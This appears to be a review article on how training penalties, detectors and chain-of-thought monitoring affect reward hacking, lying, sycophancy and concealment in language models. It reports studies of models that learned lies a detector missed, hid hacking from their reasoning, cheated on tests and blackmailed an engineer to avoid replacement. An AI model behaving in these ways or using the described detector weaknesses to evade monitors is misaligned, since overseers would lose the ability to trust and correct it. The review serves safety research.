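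In a simplified example of how this can happen, a model represents its opinion as one number, running from disagreement to agreement. "Yes" has a weight of +1 on this scale, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2, and each word's logit is its weight times the number. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to widen the gap between their logits. If the weights stay fixed, it can do this only by raising the number. Raising it by one lowers the logit of "Never" by two and the logit of "No" by one, but raises the logit of "Yes" by one.

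Real models use thousands of numbers, and training also adjusts their weights, but Razin and colleagues observed the same result. They gave three models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, and trained each model on one statement at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

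The same thing happened in safety training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to every unsafe request, then used DPO to train them to favour refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 per cent of the requests both responses were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer one to the other. On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not trained on.

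The mathematics implied that likelihood displacement comes from pairs of responses that the model represents in similar ways. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on those pairs raised the refusal rates. A more obvious measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict which pairs caused displacement. They also note that DPO often improves models in general use, so likelihood displacement may often be harmless there.

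A preferred answer that starts to lose probability may keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three passes. The figure was 4.21 per cent with a modified loss that pulls such answers back towards their starting probability.

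GRPO has a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers often causes right ones to gain little probability or lose some. In models that learn to use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the effect to wrong answers that have low probability or resemble right ones. The first cause is similar to the squeezing effect, and the second to the pairs of similar refusals.

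### Long answers and small samples

The three-output example treats each answer as a single unit. In practice, a penalty for a wrong answer usually applies to every token in the answer, including those in correct sentences. If the chatbot describes a calculation accurately and then falsely claims to have checked it, the penalty also makes the accurate description less likely. *TTPO* (2026) explains that rewards for good answers containing similar passages normally offset this effect. Training on penalties alone lacks those rewards, so the paper's method penalises only the tokens that look most responsible for the error.

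The formula for the average update also assumes that every possible output contributes, but developers typically sample only a handful of answers per prompt. *ANCORA* (2026) shows that with few samples, GRPO's updates concentrate on the bad outputs that were sampled, so the model may learn to avoid those without moving away from bad outputs in general. A disguised falsehood that is never sampled in training receives no penalty, even if the detector would have caught it.

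## Training experiments that penalise what a model says or does

The update rule predicts that a penalty will move probability towards alternatives that were already likely, but finding out what a particular penalty does to a real model takes an experiment. A good experiment trains one copy of the model with the penalty and one without, then counts other unwanted behaviours as well as the penalised one in both.

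### Penalising bad habits as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. A reward model scored every output. It had been trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists for the counselling task and of ordinary readers for the story task. On each task, one copy of the language model trained on these scores alone for 200 steps, and another trained with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training.

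In Dynalize, a separate language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores every five steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, for example against asking several questions in one reply. A third model, the judge, checks every output against the current list, and each habit it finds lowers the output's score by half a point. A reply that scores 1.2 and contains two listed habits ends up with 0.2. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs triggers it any more. Over the full training run, Dynalize produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories.

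To check whether the outputs were really improving, the researchers had other language models rate them on an outside benchmark for each task. Scores run from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, no penalties | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
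| Stories, no penalties | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, a sign of reward hacking. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked higher and fell much less.

The researchers also looked for the 20 counselling habits in replies to new conversations. At the end of training without penalties, more than 90 per cent of replies contained at least one habit, and the average reply contained more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Some of the most common habits, such as stacking up questions, fell to a low rate but persisted until the end. Several less common ones, such as breaking up sentences with dashes, disappeared within a few steps.

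The clearest result for a single habit comes from replies that began with "Okay". Without penalties, their share grew from almost nothing to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty targeted the habit, probably the one against filler phrases added at step 47. The five penalties already on the list had not stopped the growth.

The rise of "Okay" was probably not displacement. It became more common while the penalised model was giving up other habits, but it also spread in the unpenalised run. The reward model apparently favoured it from the start, and the earlier penalties neither caused the rise nor prevented it.

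Other habits on the list look more like substitutes for one another. Five of the 20 penalties concern explaining too much. The first, at step 25, covers padding a simple exercise with unrequested science. Later ones cover explaining why a suggested tool works (step 57), giving a mini-lecture about a symptom (step 102), explaining the mechanics of a technique (step 162) and introducing a technique by describing its benefits at length (step 177). The trained model may have shifted to new forms of lecturing, or the model that wrote the penalties may have described the same lecturing in new words. Baldo and colleagues had another check to reject duplicates, but it may have missed some. Either way, the last two habits were rare and soon disappeared, so they can't have replaced much of the original lecturing.

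One pair of example replies also shows how hard it is to tell whether a habit has gone. A patient had said that irritation "kinda took over". The unpenalised model opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week at length and proposed three exercises. The penalised model briefly asked what this had looked like, which most patients would surely prefer. But it opened with "Got it", arguably the same sort of filler as "Okay", and then asked a second question that mostly repeated the first.

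The total of fewer than two habits per reply counts only habits on the list, so it would leave out a new one that spread late in training if the model that wrote the penalties missed it. The benchmark is a partial check, since a serious new fault should have lowered the ratings. The counselling benchmark includes a rating for natural, unformulaic replies, on which Dynalize finished at 3.66 and the unpenalised model at 2.52. Two other judging models also gave Dynalize higher ratings for the same conversations. However, the researchers compared only one counselling run of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck.

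### Correcting the reward model instead

If the reward model favours bad habits, another option is to correct it. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies, in which the better reply had none of the habits on their list and the worse had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples, trained a new reward model, and used it to retrain the counsellor.

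The counsellor still learned to exploit the scores. Its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and most of the habits the researchers found this time were not on the first list. This is better evidence of displacement than the "Okay" replies, because lowering the scores of one set of habits led training to favour another.

This evidence isn't conclusive, since two runs with the same reward model might also produce different lists. Another experiment used the original reward model but had the counsellor hold longer conversations, and its list partly matched the first one. That suggests changing the reward model mattered, though the longer conversations make the comparison imperfect.

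An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The old reward model predicted the preferred reply in 78.5 per cent of test pairs and the new one in 78.6 per cent. Such tests use existing replies, whereas training keeps producing new ones and reinforces whichever score best.

### What replaced the swear words

Replacements are easier to see when the outputs are very short. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) had a small model complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier gave higher scores to less toxic completions. The completions were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of those containing a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words.

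Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of swearing, but then made little further progress. Once the model rarely swore, training rarely sampled a swear word to penalise. The researchers' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to look for low-scoring outputs that the first might still produce, then makes those outputs less likely. It reduced the probability much further, with almost no difference in average score.

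By the end, however, the model's typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor". The researchers attribute this to a quirk of the classifier and to training that did nothing to keep the text fluent. When they added a very strong KL term, which discourages drift from the starting model, the completions included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". KL terms a tenth or a hundredth as strong gave essentially the same results as no KL term.

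Hardly anyone would continue "This man is a" with "member member", so these completions don't fit the idea that probability moves to whatever was already likely. The phrase presumably scored very well, and without a KL term, training can keep moving probability towards the highest-scoring output, however odd it is. The replacement was harmless, but it made the model useless for completing the sentence.

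With an early version of RePULSe, the model soon learned to produce bad outputs that were not quite the worst. The method averaged the scores of a batch of bad outputs, then made those below the average less likely and those above it more likely. If three bad outputs score −9, −8 and −4, the average is −7, so the third becomes more likely even though it is also bad. A score acts as a penalty only if it is lower than the scores it is compared with. The researchers solved the problem by making all the sampled bad outputs less likely.

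They then tested RePULSe on two larger models, using 20,000 training prompts, a mix of harmful and harmless requests. On new prompts, it generally produced fewer very low-scoring answers than ordinary reinforcement learning for the same average performance. The example answers show little sign that the models had stopped helping. One model still explained that a plunger is an effective way to clear a drain, and the other refused to help steal cryptocurrency but offered to explain how the technology works.

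This looks like suppression without displacement, but the researchers used the same reward model to provide the training scores and to identify bad answers. They counted an answer as bad if the reward model gave it a very low score, so the count would have missed any harmful answer that the reward model had scored too highly during training.

### Counting every way to cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a task that has a reliable check, which training did not use. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that decides its training score. It can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

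The researchers kept the original problem and checked each answer against it. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the test but did not solve that problem. This definition covers every method of cheating, so it would still apply if a model stopped rewriting the test and started changing the target.

Different models cheated in different ways. One had first learned from another model's worked solutions, about 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96 per cent of problems, almost always by rewriting the test. A smaller model that had not seen those solutions cheated on about 60 per cent, always by changing the target, so a count of rewritten tests alone would have missed all of its cheating.

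The same count would show whether a penalty for cheating had worked. If a penalised model switched to another way of cheating, the overall rate of cheating would not fall, and if it gave up on the problems, its real performance would drop. Penalties worked well in the mathematics training by Zhu and colleagues, where a checker could likewise recognise every wrong final answer.

Flattery and bad counselling are much harder to count. A program can check whether an answer equals 26, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether a reply is too reassuring.

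### Better behaviour on the test, but not elsewhere

A behaviour that disappears from a test may continue in situations the test doesn't cover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, encountered this problem after finding that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be replaced could blackmail an engineer to prevent it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of scenarios, similar to those in their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not use those means. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced the rate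 to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1 per cent.

However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes a known test less useful for detecting a problem without doing much about the problem itself.

They saw a similar pattern in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

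Most of these experiments did not involve penalties, because they used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios had similar effects. Penalties are unlikely to generalise much better, since they can only act on outputs the model produces in training.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the study's finding that after later RLHF, the model still misbehaved, but only in some contexts. Anyone who tested it only in the other contexts would have thought the safety training had worked.

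Dubiński and colleagues investigated how this can happen. They started from an effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without telling the user may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training examples with good ones. Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training examples. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the bad examples, 25 per cent were misaligned. With only 20 per cent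 insecure code in the mixture, the figure was still 22 per cent.

The cue could also be non-technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

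Training on good examples afterwards did not eliminate the misbehaviour either. After training on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

This is concealment, though nothing suggests that the models were trying to deceive anyone. The remedies often removed misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and made it less common even when a cue was present. But these experiments again used supervised training. A penalty might work better if the developer applied it to the model's responses to the cues, though the developer would need to know which cues to include.

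### Teaching reasons instead of correct answers

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked unlike their tests. In their "difficult advice" examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, but Claude faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. Training on these examples improved Claude's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests as much as training on the largest set of artificial dilemmas did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The advice training also produced the best overall result in the audits.

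The quality of the advice mattered, and merely showing the model an acceptable answer was not enough. Claude wrote a first answer to each user, then revised it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this revision, misbehaviour on the tests rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think that a model without relevant safety training may fall back on the picture of AIs it learned from science fiction, where they often behave badly, and that the new stories change that picture.

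This would explain why the training carried over to new situations, but it remains a hypothesis. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Developers still need to correct the scores to prevent that.

More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of conversations in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers kept the requests but varied the surrounding instructions and added descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need to use. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, though the gain was small. This suggests an easy way to help reinforcement learning generalise.

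### Permitting the behaviour during training

Another alternative is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the model learns to misbehave only when asked, it should behave well the rest of the time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they instead put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

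In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a model on programming solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer and failed on other inputs. A model whose training prompts explicitly asked for such solutions later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse.

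Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model less. The mathematics of a single softmax supports this. When a model learns to imitate an output it already gives with probability $p$, a training step raises that output's logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the model would cheat 5 per cent of the time without the instruction and 90 per cent with it, the instruction reduces $1-p$ from 0.95 to 0.10.

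This can't be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better if they made the untrained model misbehave more, but the method also worked on the programming model, which none of their instructions made cheat before training. The model may also learn to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction. That would explain why the instruction can later bring the behaviour back, which is the method's main weakness.

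Dubiński and colleagues found this weakness in three sets of training examples. Inoculated models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when given the original instruction. Some harmless instructions with a similar form, and some with the opposite meaning, also triggered misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring out wider misbehaviour, although they had never used that sentence in training. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models.

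The wording of the instruction can also determine which behaviour the method prevents. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the assistant praised it. As a side effect, the model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model in training to behave "as if the above solution is correct" reduced this agreement, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but not agreement with wrong solutions, and some increased that agreement, which a developer who measured only praise would have missed.

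Sometimes the instruction fails because the model won't follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful behaviour often failed to produce any, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rephrasings asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested.

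A penalty needs a detector that can recognise the unwanted behaviour in each output. Inoculation may be more useful when the developer can describe the behaviour but can't pick out the examples that contain it, because the developer can put the same instruction before every example. Wichers and colleagues found that adding the instruction to examples without the behaviour did not significantly harm the model's task performance, though in one setting it made the model worse at following instructions in general.

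## Training experiments in which a detector triggers the penalty

A developer may have a detector that recognises many unwanted outputs but not all of them. If training penalises only what the detector flags, a model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses. The training scores look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need another measure of the behaviour that isn't used in training.

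### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built about 65,000 conversations in which someone asks a chatbot about information in its instructions. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a lie, which they define as an answer that directly contradicts the instructions.

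In the imagined scenario, a developer has two kinds of raters. Cheap raters believe the model's lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive raters recognise them. The developer pays expensive raters to label 5 per cent of the data and uses those labels to train a detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The developer then sends only flagged answers to an expensive rater. A truthful answer earns 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, so lying is still the best strategy if the detector misses it.

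Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting ratings and used another model, GPT-4o, to count the lies in the trained models' answers to new questions. The table covers three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in training (%) | Trained model's answers that were lies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

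With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85 per cent of the trained models' answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 per cent for realistic detectors.

If the weakest detector in the table missed lies at random, a model that always lied would average 2 × 0.43 − 1 × 0.57 = 0.29 points, and a model that always told the truth would get 1. Lying would score higher than telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. The model must therefore have learned to tell the sorts of lie that the detector tended to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the trained models' lies almost always escaped the detector used in training.

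GRPO gives a model many chances to discover lies that the detector misses, because the model trains on its own answers. DPO used fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tried out its own lies. It apparently learned how much the raters liked lies in general, but not which lies the detector would miss.

The strength of the KL term, which discourages drift from the starting model, also had a large effect. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak KL term led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, and a stronger one reduced lying towards zero. The strength of the term mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies.

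The KL term can only preserve honesty that the starting model already has, and Llama had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that a strong KL term is practical for the most advanced models. Using a more powerful reward model might increase lying, since in their experiments it generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. The reward model presumably learned more accurately which lies the detector missed, and the policy then learned to tell them.

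### How strong the penalty has to be

In the lie-detector experiments, missed lies were the main problem. A penalty can also fail when the detector works, if it subtracts less reward than the behaviour adds.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The model had up to three turns to write a program, see the test results and revise. It could cheat, for example by storing the expected outputs instead of calculating them. Passing the visible tests earned 1 point. The researchers then subtracted the detector's score (from 0 to 1) multiplied by a penalty weight. A separate language model judged whether each passing solution was honest.

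The experiments compared two detectors that read activations. HackTrace uses the activations that the model computes while writing its code. The other detector appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the finished work, then reads the activations at that point. The table gives averages over 16 training runs for each version, measured on problems the model had not trained on.

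| Penalty weight | Cheating among passing solutions, HackTrace (%) | Cheating among passing solutions, honesty question (%) | Attempts that passed honestly, HackTrace (%) | Attempts that passed honestly, honesty question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6 | 81.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 52.5 | 9.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 38.8 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 27.4 | 28.5 |

At a weight of 0.5, a model that cheats successfully keeps at least half a point, however certain the detector is, while an honest failure earns nothing. At a weight of 1, successful cheating earns the same as an honest failure if the detector is certain. At a weight of 10, a detector score of just 0.2 subtracts 2 points, which is more than a pass is worth, so cheating earns less than an honest failure even when the detector is far from certain.

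The share of attempts that passed honestly more than tripled under the strong penalty, so the penalty did not just make the model give up. But not every honest pass was a correct solution. Across the runs with strong penalties, 16 to 17 per cent of attempts passed honestly and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty.

The researchers told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", which is more encouragement to cheat than most users would give. When they removed such encouragement from a version in which the model couldn't change the tests, it cheated in only about 1 per cent of attempts, even without a penalty. The experiment shows that a penalty can overcome an instruction to cheat, but cheating that a model has learned without instructions might be harder to remove.

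A short experiment can also be misleading about how well a detector will work over longer training. At a weight of 1, HackTrace and the honesty question gave fairly similar results after 120 training steps. When Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs to 360 steps, cheating disappeared with HackTrace, but with the honesty question 51 per cent of passing solutions cheated.

Another run used a detector based only on the words in the code, with the same penalty weight of 10. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing solutions during training. HackTrace, which was not used to train the model in that run, flagged 96 per cent of the cheating solutions. This is a good reason for developers to keep a second detector out of training. A detector doesn't have to read activations to suppress cheating, though, because one based on the structure and contents of the finished files kept cheating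 at about 1 per cent over 240 steps.

A detector trained on successful cheating may miss attempts that fail. For example, if a model deletes one failing test but another test still fails, the detector may treat the deletion as innocent. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors this way, most of them rated attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem more than half the time. A penalty based on such a detector would not apply until the model learned to cheat successfully.

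### Why an accurate detector can fail

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had less success with a similar task. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. Without penalties, it learned to cheat in all ten runs. When they penalised any answer that a detector flagged, most runs still ended in cheating. The detector was either a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) or a larger language model acting as a judge.

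To find out why, Wong and colleagues made artificial detectors by randomly changing some of the true labels. Detectors that were right 90 or even 70 per cent of the time worked as well as the real ones or better, although the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. With the 90 per cent detector, they estimate that cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real detector's errors follow patterns, so a model can learn to cheat in ways the detector misses and earn more than that average, as the lying models did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

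The probe's training data may explain much of the difference from Jiang and colleagues' results. Wong and colleagues first trained their probe on other tasks. They then trained a new one on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat on these same problems. The new probe suppressed cheating, and none of the repeats of those three runs ended with the model cheating. Jiang and colleagues had trained their detectors on the same model's attempts at the same kind of problem from the start.

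Larger or more frequent penalties reduced cheating here too, but they had a side effect that did not appear with HackTrace. When the penalty rose in proportion to the detector's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct answer, 40 per cent of runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers. Wong and colleagues count those runs as failures, though they would have looked like successes if only cheating had been measured.

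They also tried leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. This stopped training from making the probe less reliable, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. Leaving out answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

Using easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. Cheating became dominant in all the unpenalised runs on hard problems but in only 60 per cent of those on easy ones, where it also appeared about 70 steps later. If a model can already solve a problem honestly some of the time, training can reinforce those honest solutions before the model discovers the loophole.

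Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions in which a patient suggested a diagnosis, and it could earn half a point for agreeing with a wrong one. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The original penalties based on the probe had no effect in either task. For the improved version, they made the detectors flag more answers, used easier questions, replaced the judge with a more capable one and dropped the answers that the probe flagged.

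For the medical questions, both improved detectors reduced sycophancy by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. For the biographies, the improved judge reduced reward hacking by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by 9. The probe had detected 68 per cent of the invented facts in its training data, but only about 30 per cent of the reward hacking that emerged during the model's training.

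Wong and colleagues warn that no method eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance, although the judge for the medical questions came close. They tested one small model on tasks where they knew the loophole and could identify every use of it. Developers of larger systems often won't have that advantage.

Researchers can also misjudge whether a detector has failed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) criticises studies in which a truth probe appears to stop working after training or when a prompt calls for deception. If every example used to fit the probe comes from a model giving the prescribed answer, and that answer is also true, the labels can't separate truth from obedience. Two probes can then both score perfectly on new examples of that kind but disagree completely on other examples. In the same trials, where the user was introduced as a rival, one probe scored 0.080 and the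 other 0.986, with 0.5 being chance. The lower score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had lost or hidden its representation of the truth. The counts of lies and cheating above did not depend on the probes, so this criticism doesn't affect them.

### Penalties on the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text often reveals a plan to cheat, so it seems a natural place to apply a penalty. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known experiment on this idea, in models that could exploit flawed programming tests.

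In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, as described by Cundy and Gleave, a language model read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. Baker and colleagues also had a reliable way to identify reward hacking but used it only for evaluation. The penalised model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the detector. Wong and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such penalties can fail to suppress the hacking itself. The result was concealment, because the model stated its intention less often but continued to hack the reward.

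The penalty applied to admitting the plan, while the flawed tests still rewarded carrying it out. A model that hacked without writing about it therefore got the full score, like the disguised falsehood in the three-output example. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites four later papers that also found reasoning becoming less informative under pressure from a detector. It also cites Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found the problem when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the answer, as it did for Baker and colleagues' model.

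Baker and colleagues' work is difficult to replicate exactly because their training environment is not public. Wong and colleagues released their own environments partly for this reason, but they trained the model without a chain of thought, so their results concern penalties on the answer.

OpenAI responded to its finding with a policy against scoring chains of thought during training. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of OpenAI's Instant and mini models among the affected models. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

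*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the evidence on accidentally grading a model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that scored the answers accidentally received the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of training episodes. This had no measurable effect on their scores, and a standard measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed about the same. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar result on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

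Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but describes a case that this evidence would not reveal. A model that mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected episodes, and lost points each time, might learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 per cent, but points out that the training was so extensive that even very weak pressure could have had an effect.

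Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the reasoning to the system that scored the model, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

None of these accidents contradicts Baker and colleagues' result. Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised signs of hacking, whereas the accidents only exposed the reasoning to the scoring systems, and this exposure may rarely have changed a score.

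### What scoring the answers does to the reasoning

Leaving the chain of thought unscored may not fully protect it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on one can change the other. Wong and colleagues cite a paper by Drori and colleagues as evidence that training against a detector that reads only the outputs can also make the reasoning less revealing. Hadida and colleagues report in the title of a 2026 paper that this effect can generalise to unseen tasks.

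Redwood thinks such spillover is a plausible reason why Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. It suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes think in the answer, so training on answers also shapes the reasoning. Redwood thinks this probably matters more than the accidental scoring, but presents the explanation as a guess.

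Yan and Hewitt found that a model's reasoning can hide reward hacking even when nobody penalises the model for admitting it. They trained three models on tasks where the score contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a point. Other models trained with scores that matched the instructions. By the end of training, the models with the faulty scores hacked in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others.

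A language model that read only the task and the chain of thought flagged 18 per cent of the hacks. A more capable detector did only slightly better, because the reasoning often showed no sign of a hack. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, although some answers were three times the limit. Removing the word limit from the instructions did not solve the problem, so an explicit contradiction between the instructions and the score was not the only cause.

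This differs from spillover caused by a penalty. The scores rewarded the hacking, and the reasoning never became informative as hacking increased, so there is no sign that training removed admissions the models would otherwise have made. But if a model in another experiment hacks without mentioning it after a penalty, the penalty may not be the reason, so researchers need to compare it with a model trained without the penalty.

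Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the reasoning more informative. After a first training run, they showed another language model a selection of answers with their scores and asked it to describe what kinds of answers scored well. They then started training again and added this description to the prompt for half of the sampled answers. They trained the model on all the answers as if the prompt had never included the description, so it learned to state in its reasoning what the scores actually rewarded.

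The method raised the share of hacks that the detector flagged from 18 to 85 per cent, but it did little to stop the models from hacking, which they still did in 79 per cent of cases. It also caused more false alarms about models trained with the correct scores, especially when the task was to judge other models' answers.

### Training against covert actions

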